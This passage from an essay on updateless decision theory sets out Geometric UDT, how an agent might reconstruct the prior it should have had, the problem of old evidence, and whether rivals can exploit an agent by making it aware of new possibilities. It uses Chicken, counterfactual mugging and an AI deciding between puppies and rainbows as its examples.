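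### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's solution is to treat the hypotheses as though they were parties to a negotiation. Geometric UDT has three steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses.
2. Work out what an updateful agent would do, and how much that is worth under each hypothesis. This is the fallback.
3. For each possible policy, work out its gain over the fallback under each hypothesis, multiply the gains together, and choose the policy with the largest product.

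The last step is the Nash bargaining solution, with the updateful policy as the outcome if the parties fail to agree.

In the example, an updateful AI makes whatever people value in each world, so the fallback is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Let r be the total amount of rainbows a policy makes in the two worlds, where 1 is enough to fill one world. The policy is worth 100r under the rainbow hypothesis and 90(2 − r) under the puppy hypothesis, so its gains are

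100(r − 1) and 90(1 − r).

The policy does worse than the fallback when people value puppies if r is above 1, and when they value rainbows if r is below 1, so no policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses. The product of the gains is −9,000(r − 1)², which is highest, at 0, when r is 1. An AI that follows this rule will never make only rainbows, because that would score 100 × (−90) = −9,000.

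The AI is still updateless in a sense, because its policy is also optimal under a fixed prior. That prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 and puppies 10/19, which exactly offsets the lower value of puppies. Demski calls this the fair prior, in contrast to the honest prior, which reflects what the AI actually believes and gives each a probability of ½.

Geometric UDT can do better than an updateful agent when there are gains to share. Suppose the climate in each world suits the product that people there don't value, so the AI could make twice as much of it. By making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, the AI would produce 200 instead of 100 if people value rainbows, and 180 instead of 90 if they value puppies. Geometric UDT would choose this exchange. An updateful AI would miss it because it would ignore the other world once it knew what people valued.

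Demski also suggests weighting each gain by the probability of its hypothesis, for example by raising the gain to the power of that probability. Splitting one hypothesis into two identical halves then doesn't change the result, whereas without the weights that hypothesis would count twice.

### What the fallback allows

The choice of fallback matters as much as the rule for sharing gains. In his 2024 essay, Demski sketched a bargain between heads and tails in the repeated mugging. The agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 up to five times. The fallback is ending up with nothing, so the rule multiplies the agent's final wealth on heads by its final wealth on tails.

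| Times the agent agrees | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should agree twice and then refuse, which fits the intuition that it is worth paying Omega sometimes but not forever. But with the fallback that Demski adopted in 2025, the rule would have the agent refuse every time. An updateful agent never pays and keeps its $500, so an agent that makes any payment does worse than an updateful one on tails.

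An agent can avoid this by treating the whole situation, including both outcomes of the coin flip, as a single hypothesis. In the ordinary mugging, paying then has an expected gain of 450 dollars, so the agent pays. The agent's choice therefore depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses, and Demski gives no rule for doing this.

Even with a sensible division, an unlikely hypothesis can block a gain. Suppose the agent treats Omega as one hypothesis and No-mega, who rewards those who would refuse Omega, as another. The fallback of refusing is worth nothing under the Omega hypothesis and $1,000 under the No-mega hypothesis. Paying would gain $450 under the first and lose $1,000 under the second. An agent using Geometric UDT therefore refuses, however improbable No-mega is, because changing the probability weights doesn't remove the loss. Lizard World, which rewards updateful policies,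 would have the same effect. The rule guarantees that the agent does no worse on Earth than an updateful agent would, but it can also prevent the agent from doing any better.

Demski describes a similar weakness himself. Suppose one hypothesis is that people want as many lawns as possible, and another that they want as few as possible. A policy that changes the number of lawns is worse than the fallback under one of these hypotheses. A policy that leaves the number unchanged gains nothing under either, so the product is zero whatever it gains under the others. The exchange of puppies and rainbows would score 100 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0, no better than the fallback. If the agent considers every possible set of values, as it might when generating them with machine learning, each will have an exact opposite, so no policy will improve on the fallback under all of them. Demski suggests that the agent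 might then look for gains only within a coalition of hypotheses that almost certainly includes the right one.

A reader found a more basic flaw in the formula: two losses multiply to a positive number. In the version of the example where people care only about the actual world, making the opposite of what they value in each world loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other. The product is +9,000, while the fallback scores 0, so the formula taken literally selects the worst policy. This is easy to fix. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) restricts the Nash solution to outcomes that leave neither party below the fallback. With that restriction, the AI makes what people value in each world.

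### Whether only rainbows would be a mistake

The most serious objection is that an AI with nosy values would be right to make only rainbows. One reader argued that if people care equally about both worlds, it makes no difference which one they are in, and the AI should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided that an even mixture of the two hypotheses best describes what people want. But he had in mind people who have definite values and don't yet know what they are. If they value puppies, making only rainbows is a catastrophe that the AI could have avoided.

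Demski concluded that Geometric UDT is better by people's true values, whatever they are. That is true only in comparison with the updateful policy, which it never does worse than. If people value rainbows, making only rainbows is worth 200 to them, and Geometric UDT gives them 100. It protects them against the possibility that they value puppies, but at even odds this protection lowers expected value by 5. Accepting that loss is reasonable, as it is when people insure a house, but someone who simply maximises expected value would not accept it. In an earlier draft of his reply, which he posted alongside the final one, Demski began to suspect that the case for matching the AI's actions to people's true values assumes that those values are not nosy.

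Another approach is to look for better options before settling the dispute. London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. For instance, an agent might value an option at 50 and expect reflection to distinguish two equally likely versions of it, worth 80 and 20. The average is still 50, but after reflecting the agent can choose the version worth 80. The proof assumes that the agent's present valuation equals the average of those it expects to have after reflection, much like Awareness Reflection, and that the agent thinks the versions might differ in value. It also assumes that reflection uses no resources. If each round does use resources and brings a smaller gain than the last, the agent should stop when the expected gain is worth less than the resources needed.

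The same process can settle conflicts. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Suppose the AI discovers a landscape of misty meadows with 80 per cent as many puppies as a world devoted to puppies and 80 per cent as many rainbows as a world devoted to rainbows. Making it in both worlds is worth 160 if people value rainbows and 144 if they value puppies. These figures exceed the fallback by 60 and 54, and the expected value is 152, compared with 100 for making only rainbows. The meadows would now rank above all the earlier policies under both geometric UDT and ordinary updateless choice. But an AI that had already committed to making only rainbows could use the discovery only if it was willing to choose its policy again.

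## Can an agent reconstruct the prior it should have had?

An agent that chooses its policy again needs a prior. Macé and colleagues want it to use the probability it should have given the new possibility at time 0. But the agent has to work out that probability later, often after seeing the evidence. Alice, for example, thinks of crazy predictors only after she has seen the predictor dare. She then has to decide whether their prior probability should have been above 1/10, in which case she swerves.

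### Four methods for one case

The principle of indifference gives each possibility equal probability, so the crazy type gets 1/2 if Alice lists only two types of driver. But if she distinguishes ten kinds of normal driver by how they make their predictions, the crazy type gets 1/11 and she keeps going. If she instead divides the crazy type into drivers who misjudge her, drivers who dare by mistake and drivers who would rather crash than give way, these three types get 3/4 between them. She draws up the list after seeing the dare, when she can easily work out whether each division will lead her to keep going or give way.

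A preference for simple hypotheses gives Alice a definite answer once she has chosen a language to describe them in. The crazy type's program, "always dare", is very short, whereas the normal type's program has to model Alice and compare his options. If the crazy type takes five bits fewer to describe, he is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable as the normal type, so his probability is 32/33, or about 0.97. But in a language with a single word for "does what is best for himself", the crazy type may take longer to describe because he is an exception to a general rule. If he takes five bits more, his probability is 1/33, or about 0.03.

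Alice could also take up Macé and colleagues' suggestion and ask how evolution produces crazy drivers. Suppose that, given what she knew at time 0, she should have put the chance of an evolutionary process that favours them at 0.2. Suppose also that 30 per cent of drivers would be crazy if it had taken place, and 1 per cent if not. Her prior should then have been

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068,

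so she keeps going. This method is the most promising, because it uses knowledge that bears on the question. But it needs a probability for the process itself, and if Alice had never thought about how drivers evolve, she has to reconstruct that figure too. The answer also depends on which population she considers. Drivers in general nearly always give way to avoid a crash, but drivers who agree to play Chicken may not.

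Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, allows for an agent's uncertainty about its own starting point. He was looking for a rule that would help agents who cannot bind themselves. In one of his cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, each half the size of the last. Each slice is worth taking whatever she does about the others. But if she takes infinitely many she is out of Eden, which costs her 10 units, and she ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent avoids such results by following the strategy that is best by its initial credences, its degrees of belief at the start. If it is unsure what those were, it averages over the candidates:

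value of a strategy = Σ cr(icᵢ) × (expected utility of the strategy by icᵢ).

Here icᵢ is one candidate for the initial credences, and cr(icᵢ) is the agent's present probability that it is the right one. Suppose Alice is 75 per cent confident that she started with a credence of 0.02 in a crazy predictor and 25 per cent confident that she started with 0.3. Always daring is then worth 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × (−3) = −0.9, which is better than the −1 she gets by swerving after a dare. If she were 70 and 30 per cent confident instead, always daring would be worth −1.04, and she should swerve.

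It is hard to say what should count as initial credences. Alice's actual first credences left out crazy drivers, and Meacham finds it arbitrary to give such authority to whatever someone happened to believe first. He prefers ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. He also mentions the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Both suggestions are closer to what Alice needs, but neither gives her a number. She already knew a good deal about drivers at time 0, so she would also have to condition the ur-priors on that knowledge.

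In the later paper *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham asks what ur-priors would have to be like to make room for a new theory. Someone gives 0.4 to theory T and 0.6 to theory U, and then thinks of V, which excludes both. If her ur-priors are her first credences, V normally stays at zero permanently. If they are her evidential standards, which include what she finds plausible before she has any evidence, they can make room for V because such standards can change. But Meacham gives no rule for how they should change, and suggests that there may not be one. Alice can therefore describe her revision as a change in her ur-priors, but she still has to decide between 0.02 and 0.3.

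### Old evidence and new theories

Philosophers of science have long struggled with a similar problem. In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble explaining how evidence can support a theory that comes along later. Astronomers already knew of an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein found that general relativity explained it, and he took this as powerful support for the theory. But someone who is already certain of the evidence E has P(E) = 1, so for any theory H

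P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H),

and conditioning on E cannot raise the probability of H. This is the problem of old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, argue that the problem of new theories comes before it. Until somebody has formulated a theory, it has no probability for the evidence to raise.

One response is to ask how probable the theory would have seemed to the agent if she had not known the evidence. Meacham points out that different ways of imagining her without that knowledge may give different answers. What she would have believed may also be a poor guide to what she should have believed. In an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, an author knows that her work is popular and takes this as evidence that it is important. If she had not known it was popular, she would not have thought popularity was evidence of importance. Alice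 likewise cannot settle her prior just by imagining what she would have said about crazy drivers the day before.

Wenmackers and Romeijn let the agent insert the new hypothesis retroactively, as their food inspector did when she thought of contaminated test strips. The agent scales down the other priors in proportion, as in reverse Bayesianism, and then recalculates the probability of every hypothesis from the evidence so far. The inspector gave contamination the same prior as its rivals, but other priors lead to very different results. In the table, the rest of the prior is split equally between the hypotheses that the restaurant follows the rules and that it breaks them.

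| Retroactive prior for contaminated strips | Probability after five positive tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.9997 |
| 1 in 64 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 620,000 | 0.01 |

Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest taking the prior from base rates or other objective information. The inspector might know how often strips from this manufacturer are contaminated. Without such information, she could decide what she wants to believe and look up the prior in the table that leads to it. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, note that she can get any probability she chooses from some retroactive prior, as long as the evidence was possible under the new hypothesis. An updateless agent could similarly start from the policy it now wants to follow and "reconstruct" a prior under which that policy is best.

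Wenmackers and Romeijn also considered a version in which the agent gives the new hypothesis a present probability without going back to a prior. They worried that this leaves her so much freedom that the old evidence might have no effect. In the version they recommend, she normally reasons on the supposition that one of her current hypotheses is true, and returns to the priors only when a new hypothesis turns up.

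### How new hypotheses can crowd out the truth

If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a positive prior, then with probability 1 her forecasts converge to the true probabilities as data come in. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether the same holds for an open-minded Bayesian once she has added the true hypothesis to her list. It does if there is a limit to how many further hypotheses she adds, because after the last one she is an ordinary Bayesian. But if she keeps adding them, her forecasts may never converge.

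A simplified version of their counterexample uses a fair coin. The agent's list includes the true hypothesis that the coin is fair, with nearly all of the prior. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes that exactly this sequence of heads and tails was bound to occur, and that the next toss has a 0.9 chance of landing heads. The agent gives this idea a retroactive prior of only 0.001. But a fair coin had a chance of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, of producing the sequence, whereas the new hypothesis gives it probability 1. The odds in favour of the new hypothesis are therefore about

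0.001 × 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000 to 1,

and her forecast for heads jumps from 0.5 to almost 0.9.

Suppose that under this hypothesis all later tosses are fair, so her forecast soon returns to 0.5. After another 20 tosses, somebody proposes a new hypothesis that fits every toss so far, and she gives it a prior of 0.0005. Halving the prior makes little difference, because under the hypotheses already on her list the last 20 tosses had a chance of only about one in a million. Her forecast jumps again, and this can go on forever. If she keeps halving, the new hypotheses together never get more than 0.002 of the prior, and "the coin is fair" always keeps more than 99 per cent of it. Sterkenburg and de Heide find that the danger is later theories getting too much probability, rather than too little as Earman had worried.

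The guarantee fails even though the true hypothesis has such a large prior, because it applies only to an agent whose forecasts all come from a single prior. Whenever the agent here looks back, she can write down a prior that includes the truth, but that prior did not produce her forecasts, which she made before she had heard of the hypotheses that would later fit the data so well. An open-minded updateless agent could fail in the same way whenever its best policy is to follow the evidence, as in Dai's urn example. After each new hypothesis, the best policy by its revised prior would be to forecast almost as if that hypothesis were true.

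Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to give a new hypothesis no special credit for data that came in before anyone formulated it. The agent treats the hypothesis as though it had predicted the past exactly as well as she did, so its starting probability equals its prior. A new hypothesis with a prior of 0.001 moves her forecast for heads only from 0.5 to 0.5004. They prove that if the agent also takes all new priors from a limited reserve, her forecasts of the next outcome converge on the true probabilities with probability 1, once the true hypothesis is on her list. They suspect that this also holds for forecasts of the more distant future, but have not proved it.

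This forward-looking method handles the endless supply of new hypotheses by giving up what Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to explain. General relativity would gain no support from Mercury's orbit. If the inspector gave the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated a prior of 1/3, its probability would still be 1/3 after the five positive tests, and she would have to test more dishes. Two more positive results would make contamination 12.5 times as probable as a breach of the rules.

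Ignoring old data is reasonable if somebody designed the hypothesis to fit them, since rescoring would count them twice. It is less reasonable if the hypothesis has independent support, as the idea of faulty test strips might. Sterkenburg and de Heide also acknowledge that researchers normally look for new hypotheses when the old ones fit badly, rather than adding them at random. Their counterexample therefore shows that retroactive priors can mislead an agent, but not that they usually do.

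The forward-looking method does not help Alice. Before she saw the predictor dare, she was certain he would swerve. A new hypothesis that shared her record would also have given the dare a probability of zero, so the dare would have ruled it out. She still has some reason to fear the kind of mistake the method is meant to prevent, because the dare gave her the idea of a driver who always dares.

### Propositions that arrive with their proofs

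Alice can at least imagine not having seen the dare. It is harder to imagine away a proof, as an agent must when Omega bets on a mathematical statement that the agent first meets together with its proof. Say that Omega asks for $100 if the statement is true, and pays $1,000 if it is false to an agent that would have paid. Let p be the prior the agent should have given the statement. A policy of paying was then worth

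−100p + 1,000(1 − p),

so the agent should pay if p is below 10/11, or about 0.91.

To find p, the agent has to imagine understanding the statement without knowing that it is true. It also has to decide how much thought it should have given the statement by time 0. With no thought, it might have chosen 1/2, in which case it should pay. If it had checked a thousand cases without finding an exception, it might have chosen 0.95, in which case it should refuse. With unlimited thought, it would have found the proof and chosen 1. The agent's actual state at time 0 does not determine which of these is right, because it had not thought about the statement at all.

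The methods Alice tried help little with mathematical statements. Suppose the statement is that a certain digit of π is 7. Indifference gives it probability 1/2 if the agent compares "true" with "false", and 1/10 if it compares the ten digits. A preference for short programs does not leave the digit uncertain, because a short program that prints π determines it. Nothing causes a digit of π to be 7, so the agent cannot reason from causes. It could use the frequency of sevens among other digits, but many mathematical statements do not belong to any such series. Meacham's ur-priors do not help either if they must obey the laws of probability, which require certainty about every logical truth. Logical induction gives intermediate probabilities to unproved statements, but the agent would still have to choose which day's probabilities to use. Macé and colleagues are unsure whether any reasonable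 principles for setting logical priors exist.

Kokotajlo, whose account of the commitment race inspired much of this work, had a more general doubt about reconstructed priors. To reconstruct one, an agent has to remove everything it has learned from observation while keeping everything it has learned by reasoning. He questioned whether the two are really so distinct. Computer simulations, for example, blur the line. Suppose Alice runs a program to find out how often evolution would produce crazy drivers. The result follows from the program by logic alone, but she learns it by looking at a screen. She can use the result in her revised prior if this counts as reasoning but has to ignore it if it counts as observation, and that could determine whether she swerves or crashes.

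A member of Macé's group agreed that nobody knows how to assign logical priors, and replied that this is a problem for every decision theory that relies on them. That is fair, but the problem is worse for open-minded agents. A closed-minded agent needs logical priors only for statements it had thought of when it chose its policy, and it sets them before it sees any later proofs. An open-minded agent has to set a new prior whenever it thinks of a new statement that matters to its policy, and by then it may already know whether the statement is true and how much it stands to lose by paying.

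## Does revising the prior differ from ordinary updating?

In the game of Chicken, open-minded and updateful agents sometimes choose differently, and we can work out exactly when. The two might have seemed equivalent, because an observation can also change an open-minded agent's policy by leading it to a new prior. Alice, for example, thinks of crazy predictors because she has seen one dare.

After a dare, an updateful Alice compares −1 for swerving with −10 for crashing, and she swerves. How common crazy predictors are doesn't matter to her, because this one has already dared, whatever his type. An open-minded Alice swerves only if p, her revised prior for the crazy type, is above 1/10. The table shows what each version of Alice does after a dare and what her policy is worth from time 0.

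| Prior for the crazy type | Updateful | Closed-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | swerves, −1 | dares, −0.5 | dares, −0.5 |
| 0.2 | swerves, −1 | dares, −2 | swerves, −1 |

The updateful Alice gets −1 in both rows because a normal predictor foresees that she will swerve, so he dares. The open-minded Alice does better by 1 − 10p when p is below 1/10, and equally well when p is higher. This assumes that the open-minded Alice has found the prior she should have had.

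Open-minded and updateful agents also respond to different things. Suppose the right prior is 0.2. If Alice saw a dare and did not think of a crazy predictor, she would keep going if she were open-minded and swerve if she were updateful. If the idea occurred to her at her desk, before any game, an open-minded Alice would change her policy immediately. Macé and colleagues say explicitly that revising a prior is not conditioning. Steele and Stefánsson describe conditioning as a conservative change, which leaves alone whatever the new information does not directly affect. An open-minded agent may reset any of its probabilities, but it does not raise the probability of what it has observed to 1.

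### How the difference could disappear

The argument that open-mindedness amounts to updateful choice starts from the observation that people usually think of a rare type of opponent only when he seems to be driving towards them. If Alice then gives a high prior to whatever would explain what she has just seen, she will give one to the crazy type, because he explains a dare perfectly. Suppose she settles on 0.3 every time. She will swerve after every dare, a normal predictor will foresee it, and she will get −1 against everyone. She could describe this in terms of priors and policies, but she would behave exactly like an updateful driver.

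Very little influence from the observation is enough to produce this result. Suppose the right prior is 0.05. Given that she meant to keep going, a dare makes it certain that the predictor is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. Now let her revised prior be a mixture of these two figures, with weight w on the one that uses the dare:

revised prior = (1 − w) × 0.05 + w × 1.

This is above 1/10 when w is above 1/19, or about 5 per cent. In the counterfactual mugging, w must be much larger to change the best policy. Paying Omega is better unless the prior for tails is above 10/11. If an agent mixes the fair ½ with the certainty that the coin has landed tails, its prior exceeds 10/11 only when w is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. Collapse is therefore a greater danger in cases like Chicken, where even a small chance of the new possibility is enough to change the best policy.

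Alice can also condition on the observation without noticing. Suppose that when she thinks of crazy predictors, she is 90 per cent confident that there are none and 10 per cent confident that they make up half of all predictors. Averaging over the two views gives a prior of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and she keeps going. But she may reason that the dare has refuted the first view, leaving only the second, so her prior becomes 0.5 and she swerves. She has not conditioned on the dare when judging this particular driver, but she has conditioned on it when judging drivers in general, which has the same effect. The economist Pietro Ortoleva modelled a similar procedure in 2012. His agent acts on its favourite prior until something happens that this prior made very improbable, and then uses the surprise to help choose another. That may be a sensible way to form beliefs, but an updateless agent that used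 it would lose the benefit of ignoring what it has seen.

Even an agent that gives every new possibility the right prior can be led astray by which possibilities come to mind. An agent that Omega has just asked for $100 has a motive to look for reasons to refuse. It thinks of No-mega, gives it a prior of 0.4 and therefore refuses. But it might equally have thought of a being that gives $1,000 to those who would *pay* Omega. Suppose this being is exactly as likely as No-mega, and that Omega and No-mega stay in the ratio 3 to 2. The probabilities become 3/7 for Omega and 2/7 for each of the others, which gives:

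- paying: 3/7 × 450 + 2/7 × 1,000 ≈ 479
- refusing: 2/7 × 1,000 ≈ 286

The agent should now pay. Its mistake came from a one-sided list, not from anything it believed about No-mega, and the list was one-sided because of how the coin had landed.

### Keeping the observation out of the prior

To avoid collapse, the agent needs a reconstructed prior that depends only on what it can now conceive of and what it knew at time 0, not on the evidence that brought the new possibility to its attention. Alice should reach the same figure in the car, after a dare, as she would have reached at her desk.

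The general principles for setting priors that Macé and colleagues hope for would meet this condition if the agent applied them without looking at its observations. But the usual principles leave much to Alice's judgement, and she already knows about the dare when she makes that judgement.

Alice could ask a friend at home, who hasn't seen anything, to estimate how common crazy predictors are. This would work for the probability, provided the friend did not guess why she was asking, but not for the list of possibilities, because Alice chooses the question. If only crazy predictors have occurred to her, she will ask only about them. She can reduce this bias by deliberately searching for possibilities that favour her original policy, but she cannot be sure of finding them.

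The agent's choices therefore still depend partly on what it observes, even when none of its probabilities do. In the formal version of the game, for example, Alice's policy can be to swerve only after a dare has given her the idea. Open-minded choice responds to observations to the extent that they change what the agent can conceive of. How close this comes to updateful choice depends on how often observations give the agent new ideas, and how often those ideas would have changed its policy if it had had them from the start.

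### Learning against commitment

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless choice, made a more general objection in 2024. He argued that learning always trades off against the strategic benefits of commitment, and that open-mindedness does not remove this tradeoff.

Suppose Omega might one day use the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, and the agent does not yet know whether that digit is even. If the agent works out the digit and lets its choices depend on the answer, it will refuse to pay when the digit is unfavourable. Omega foresees this, so it would give the agent nothing if the digit had been favourable. The agent can still collect from Omega if it never lets its choices depend on the digit, but then it cannot use the digit for anything else, such as answering a quiz question.

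An agent that knew exactly which situations lay ahead could have both advantages by committing to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it in front of Omega. But Soto pointed out that agents are usually unaware of many of the situations they will face, and of how a piece of information might help in them. This unawareness makes the trade-off much harder to manage.

In Chicken, the same choice arises over whether Alice's action should depend on the predictor's. Ideally she would get 0 against the normal type and −1 against the crazy type, which with p = 0.2 gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. No policy achieves this, because a dare looks the same from either type. The open-minded Alice chooses the best available policy and gets −1, so the trade-off leaves her 0.8 below the ideal. Soto added that Alice can face this problem without seeing a dare, because thinking hard about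 what her rival is likely to do can give her information that makes her easier to coerce.

Soto argued that learning everything and deciding afterwards what to use only moves the problem to a higher level. Either that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, in which case others can influence the agent through it, or it doesn't, in which case the agent is simply updateless. Adding more stages, so that an early self chooses how a later self will choose, can keep out more of the information that would harm the agent. But it doesn't help much, because the earliest self still has to choose when it knows almost nothing.

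On this view, agents can only choose a position between complete updatelessness and complete updatefulness. Many such positions exist, because an agent can respond to some kinds of information and not others. One reader of Soto's argument proposed that agents respond to the results of their own reasoning but not to their observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would lose money when Omega bets on digits of π, a loss the reader accepted. Soto doubted that rivals would refrain from exploiting agents that respond to reasoning, especially rivals that had committed early and from very different priors.

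Open-mindedness instead distinguishes thinking of a new possibility from changing the probability of one already considered. Someone who first thinks that she might be living in a computer simulation has thought of a new possibility, so she needs a new prior. If she later works out that, on certain assumptions, she should be fairly confident of it, she has changed a probability by reasoning alone. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an updateless agent should respond to that. New possibilities and changed probabilities often come together. A student of Newton's physics meets laws that would never have occurred to her. She also learns that an object pushed in empty space never slows down, which she may have considered before and thought unlikely. An open-minded agent has to separate the two kinds of change before it can tell how much of what it has learned should affect its policy.

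Soto seems to be right that no choice of prior can remove the trade-off. That doesn't make the way open-mindedness resolves it arbitrary. An open-minded Alice keeps going when p is below 1/10 and swerves when it is above, which is how a fully aware agent would resolve the same trade-off from time 0. But if two agents reconstruct very different priors, they will resolve it differently, and the proposal doesn't ensure that their policies will be compatible.

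### Whether information can hurt an updateless agent

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto's picture of updateless agents as afraid to learn. He replied that, for an updateless agent, learning means responding to information as its earlier self would have wanted, so it can learn anything without coming into conflict with that earlier self or with the selves it would have been if things had gone differently. The exception is when somebody punishes it specifically for knowing something, which Yudkowsky thought would be against the punisher's own interests.

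Soto agreed, and granted that he had exaggerated in describing such agents as scared. An updateless agent can look at any information, but it must decide from its prior, before it has the information, which of its actions should depend on which information. No rule for deciding this works for every prior. Two updateless agents with different priors may each conclude that daring regardless is the better policy, and crash as a result.

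He had not seen a convincing argument that superintelligent agents would avoid this by arriving at compatible beliefs or the same idea of fairness. He noted that greater intelligence makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of oneself. Bargaining may be more like playing against the copy, since every party gets better at finding ways to take a little more.

Yudkowsky's reply works well for information the agent had allowed for, such as how Omega's coin lands. The earlier self knew it might land tails and had a view about what to do then. But when Alice thinks of a crazy predictor, her earlier self has no view for her to follow. It had planned only for a dare by a normal predictor, which it was certain would never happen. To extend Yudkowsky's account to new ideas, we have to say what the earlier self *would* have wanted if it had known of the possibility, which is the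 question open-mindedness answers. That answer can still be wrong if the evidence has affected the reconstructed prior, so information can harm an open-minded agent in a way that Yudkowsky's reply does not cover.

Another participant in the discussion defended open-mindedness as a standard for choosing policies, not as a way around the trade-off. By this standard, closing its mind can be the right choice for an agent that knows of a particular reason to do so, such as that others would punish it for staying open-minded. If the agent knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded does more harm than good, so it may as well stay open-minded.

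The defence is convincing when the agent knows the reasons, but weaker when the agent doesn't, because an agent can have general grounds for suspicion without being able to name a danger. It may have noticed, for instance, that the new ideas it has during a negotiation nearly always favour giving way. It would then have good reason to distrust its revisions, at least until the negotiation is over.

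### What revision preserves

An agent that revises its prior can still stick to its policy despite mere observations. With a prior of 0.05, an open-minded Alice deters every normal predictor who can foresee her choice, although she crashes into the crazy ones. Revision also preserves cooperation between the different outcomes of a chance event, such as paying Omega on tails for the sake of a prize on heads. The agent loses both advantages if its revised prior depends on the observation, even though it still thinks of itself as updateless.

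An open-minded agent gives up a fixed plan. That need not be a great loss, because commitment is valuable for the better plans it makes possible, and consistency alone is worth little. In what philosophers call sophisticated choice, an agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. If Alice chooses this way and foresees that she would swerve after a dare, she will plan to swerve and never depart from her plan, but she will still get −1 against a normal predictor.

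The drawback is that the stability theorem Demski and colleagues proved for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once does not carry over to one that chooses again from a different prior. On Monday, Alice is certain that all predictors are normal, so she may see any later decision to swerve as a pure loss and want to prevent it, unless she suspects her list of possibilities is incomplete.

Revising the prior can also remove a threat that was working. With a revised prior of 0.2, Alice no longer deters a normal predictor, who profits just by giving her the idea of a crazy predictor.

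## Can others exploit an agent by making it aware of things?

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if, for some priors and some type of adversary, two things are true:

- The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new.
- Against that type of adversary, the policy the agent now considers best does strictly worse than the one it considered best before. (It judges both from its new awareness state.)

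Suppose Alice's revised prior for the crazy type is 0.2, above the threshold of 1/10. A normal predictor then does best to dare, which makes her aware of the crazy type and leads her to swerve. Her payoff against the normal predictor falls from 0 to −1, so both conditions hold.

She still has good reason to swerve, because by her revised prior swerving is worth −1 and always daring is worth −2. But she has to dare to be unexploitable. Following the best policy by her revised prior conflicts with being unexploitable whenever an adversary can reveal something that leads her to a policy that is better on average but worse against the adversaries who reveal it. If her revised prior were 0.05, there would be no conflict, because daring would be both the best policy and unexploitable.

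### Refusing to be exploited

Macé and colleagues also define an unexploitable version of open-minded updatelessness. Such an agent revises its policy as usual unless that would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew. Unlike a closed-minded agent, it can still respond to ideas that nobody is using against it, as when the tenant realises on her own that her landlord might sell. But in Chicken it dares after every dare, as a closed-minded agent would, no matter how high its revised prior for the crazy type.

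Macé and colleagues reject this version because it gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. They point out its practical drawback. If Alice meets a real crazy predictor, his dare will make her think of crazy predictors, and she will crash while believing that another policy would have been better.

Taken literally, the rule also makes her policy depend on where she got the idea. If she thinks of crazy predictors at her desk, no adversary made her aware of them, so she can revise her policy and swerve. If the idea comes to her in the car after a dare, she has to keep going, even though her prior is the same.

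### Acting strangely on purpose

Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness leaves the commitment race in place. An agent could commit to something so strange that others had never considered it. The others would then add it to their priors, and if they gave it enough weight, their best policy would be to give in. Anyone who foresaw this would want to make such a commitment before others did. Kokotajlo allowed that changing someone's reconstructed prior may be harder than changing what they believe after conditioning, since an act they had already considered doesn't affect the prior. But he doubted this would remove the whole problem.

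In Chicken, the strategy is risky for a driver who tries it alone. He can make Alice aware that a driver might always dare, but his dare should not affect the prior she gives that possibility. If her prior is 0.02, she keeps going and they crash, so daring makes sense for him only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that she will yield. But the right prior depends on how many drivers always dare. If more than one in ten do, and Alice could have known this at time 0, she should swerve, and all of them then gain by daring. So a race could start if enough drivers expected others to join in.

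A member of Macé's group replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy drivers from the start, because she would have chosen to swerve then too, and normal predictors would have exploited that. Kokotajlo answered that one could say the same of anyone who gives in to ordinary threats, which is hardly a defence. But never giving in is unattractive if crazy drivers are common.

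The reply also included a stronger claim, that open-mindedness gives others a reason to make an agent aware only of things it would have wanted to be aware of from the start. This is doubtful, because a rival can choose which possibilities to mention.

### Telling Alice about one type and not another

Suppose there is a third type of driver, the bluffer, who drives at everyone but turns away at the last moment if the other driver keeps going. Alice gets 0 against him if she always dares and −1 if she swerves after a dare. Suppose also that normal, crazy and bluffing drivers should have prior weights of 4, 1 and 6. Her best policy depends on which types she has thought of:

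| Types Alice has thought of | Prior for the crazy type | Always dare | Swerve after a dare | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | −1 | dare |
| Normal and crazy | 1/5 | −2 | −1 | swerve |
| Normal, crazy and bluffing | 1/11 | −0.91 | −1 | dare |

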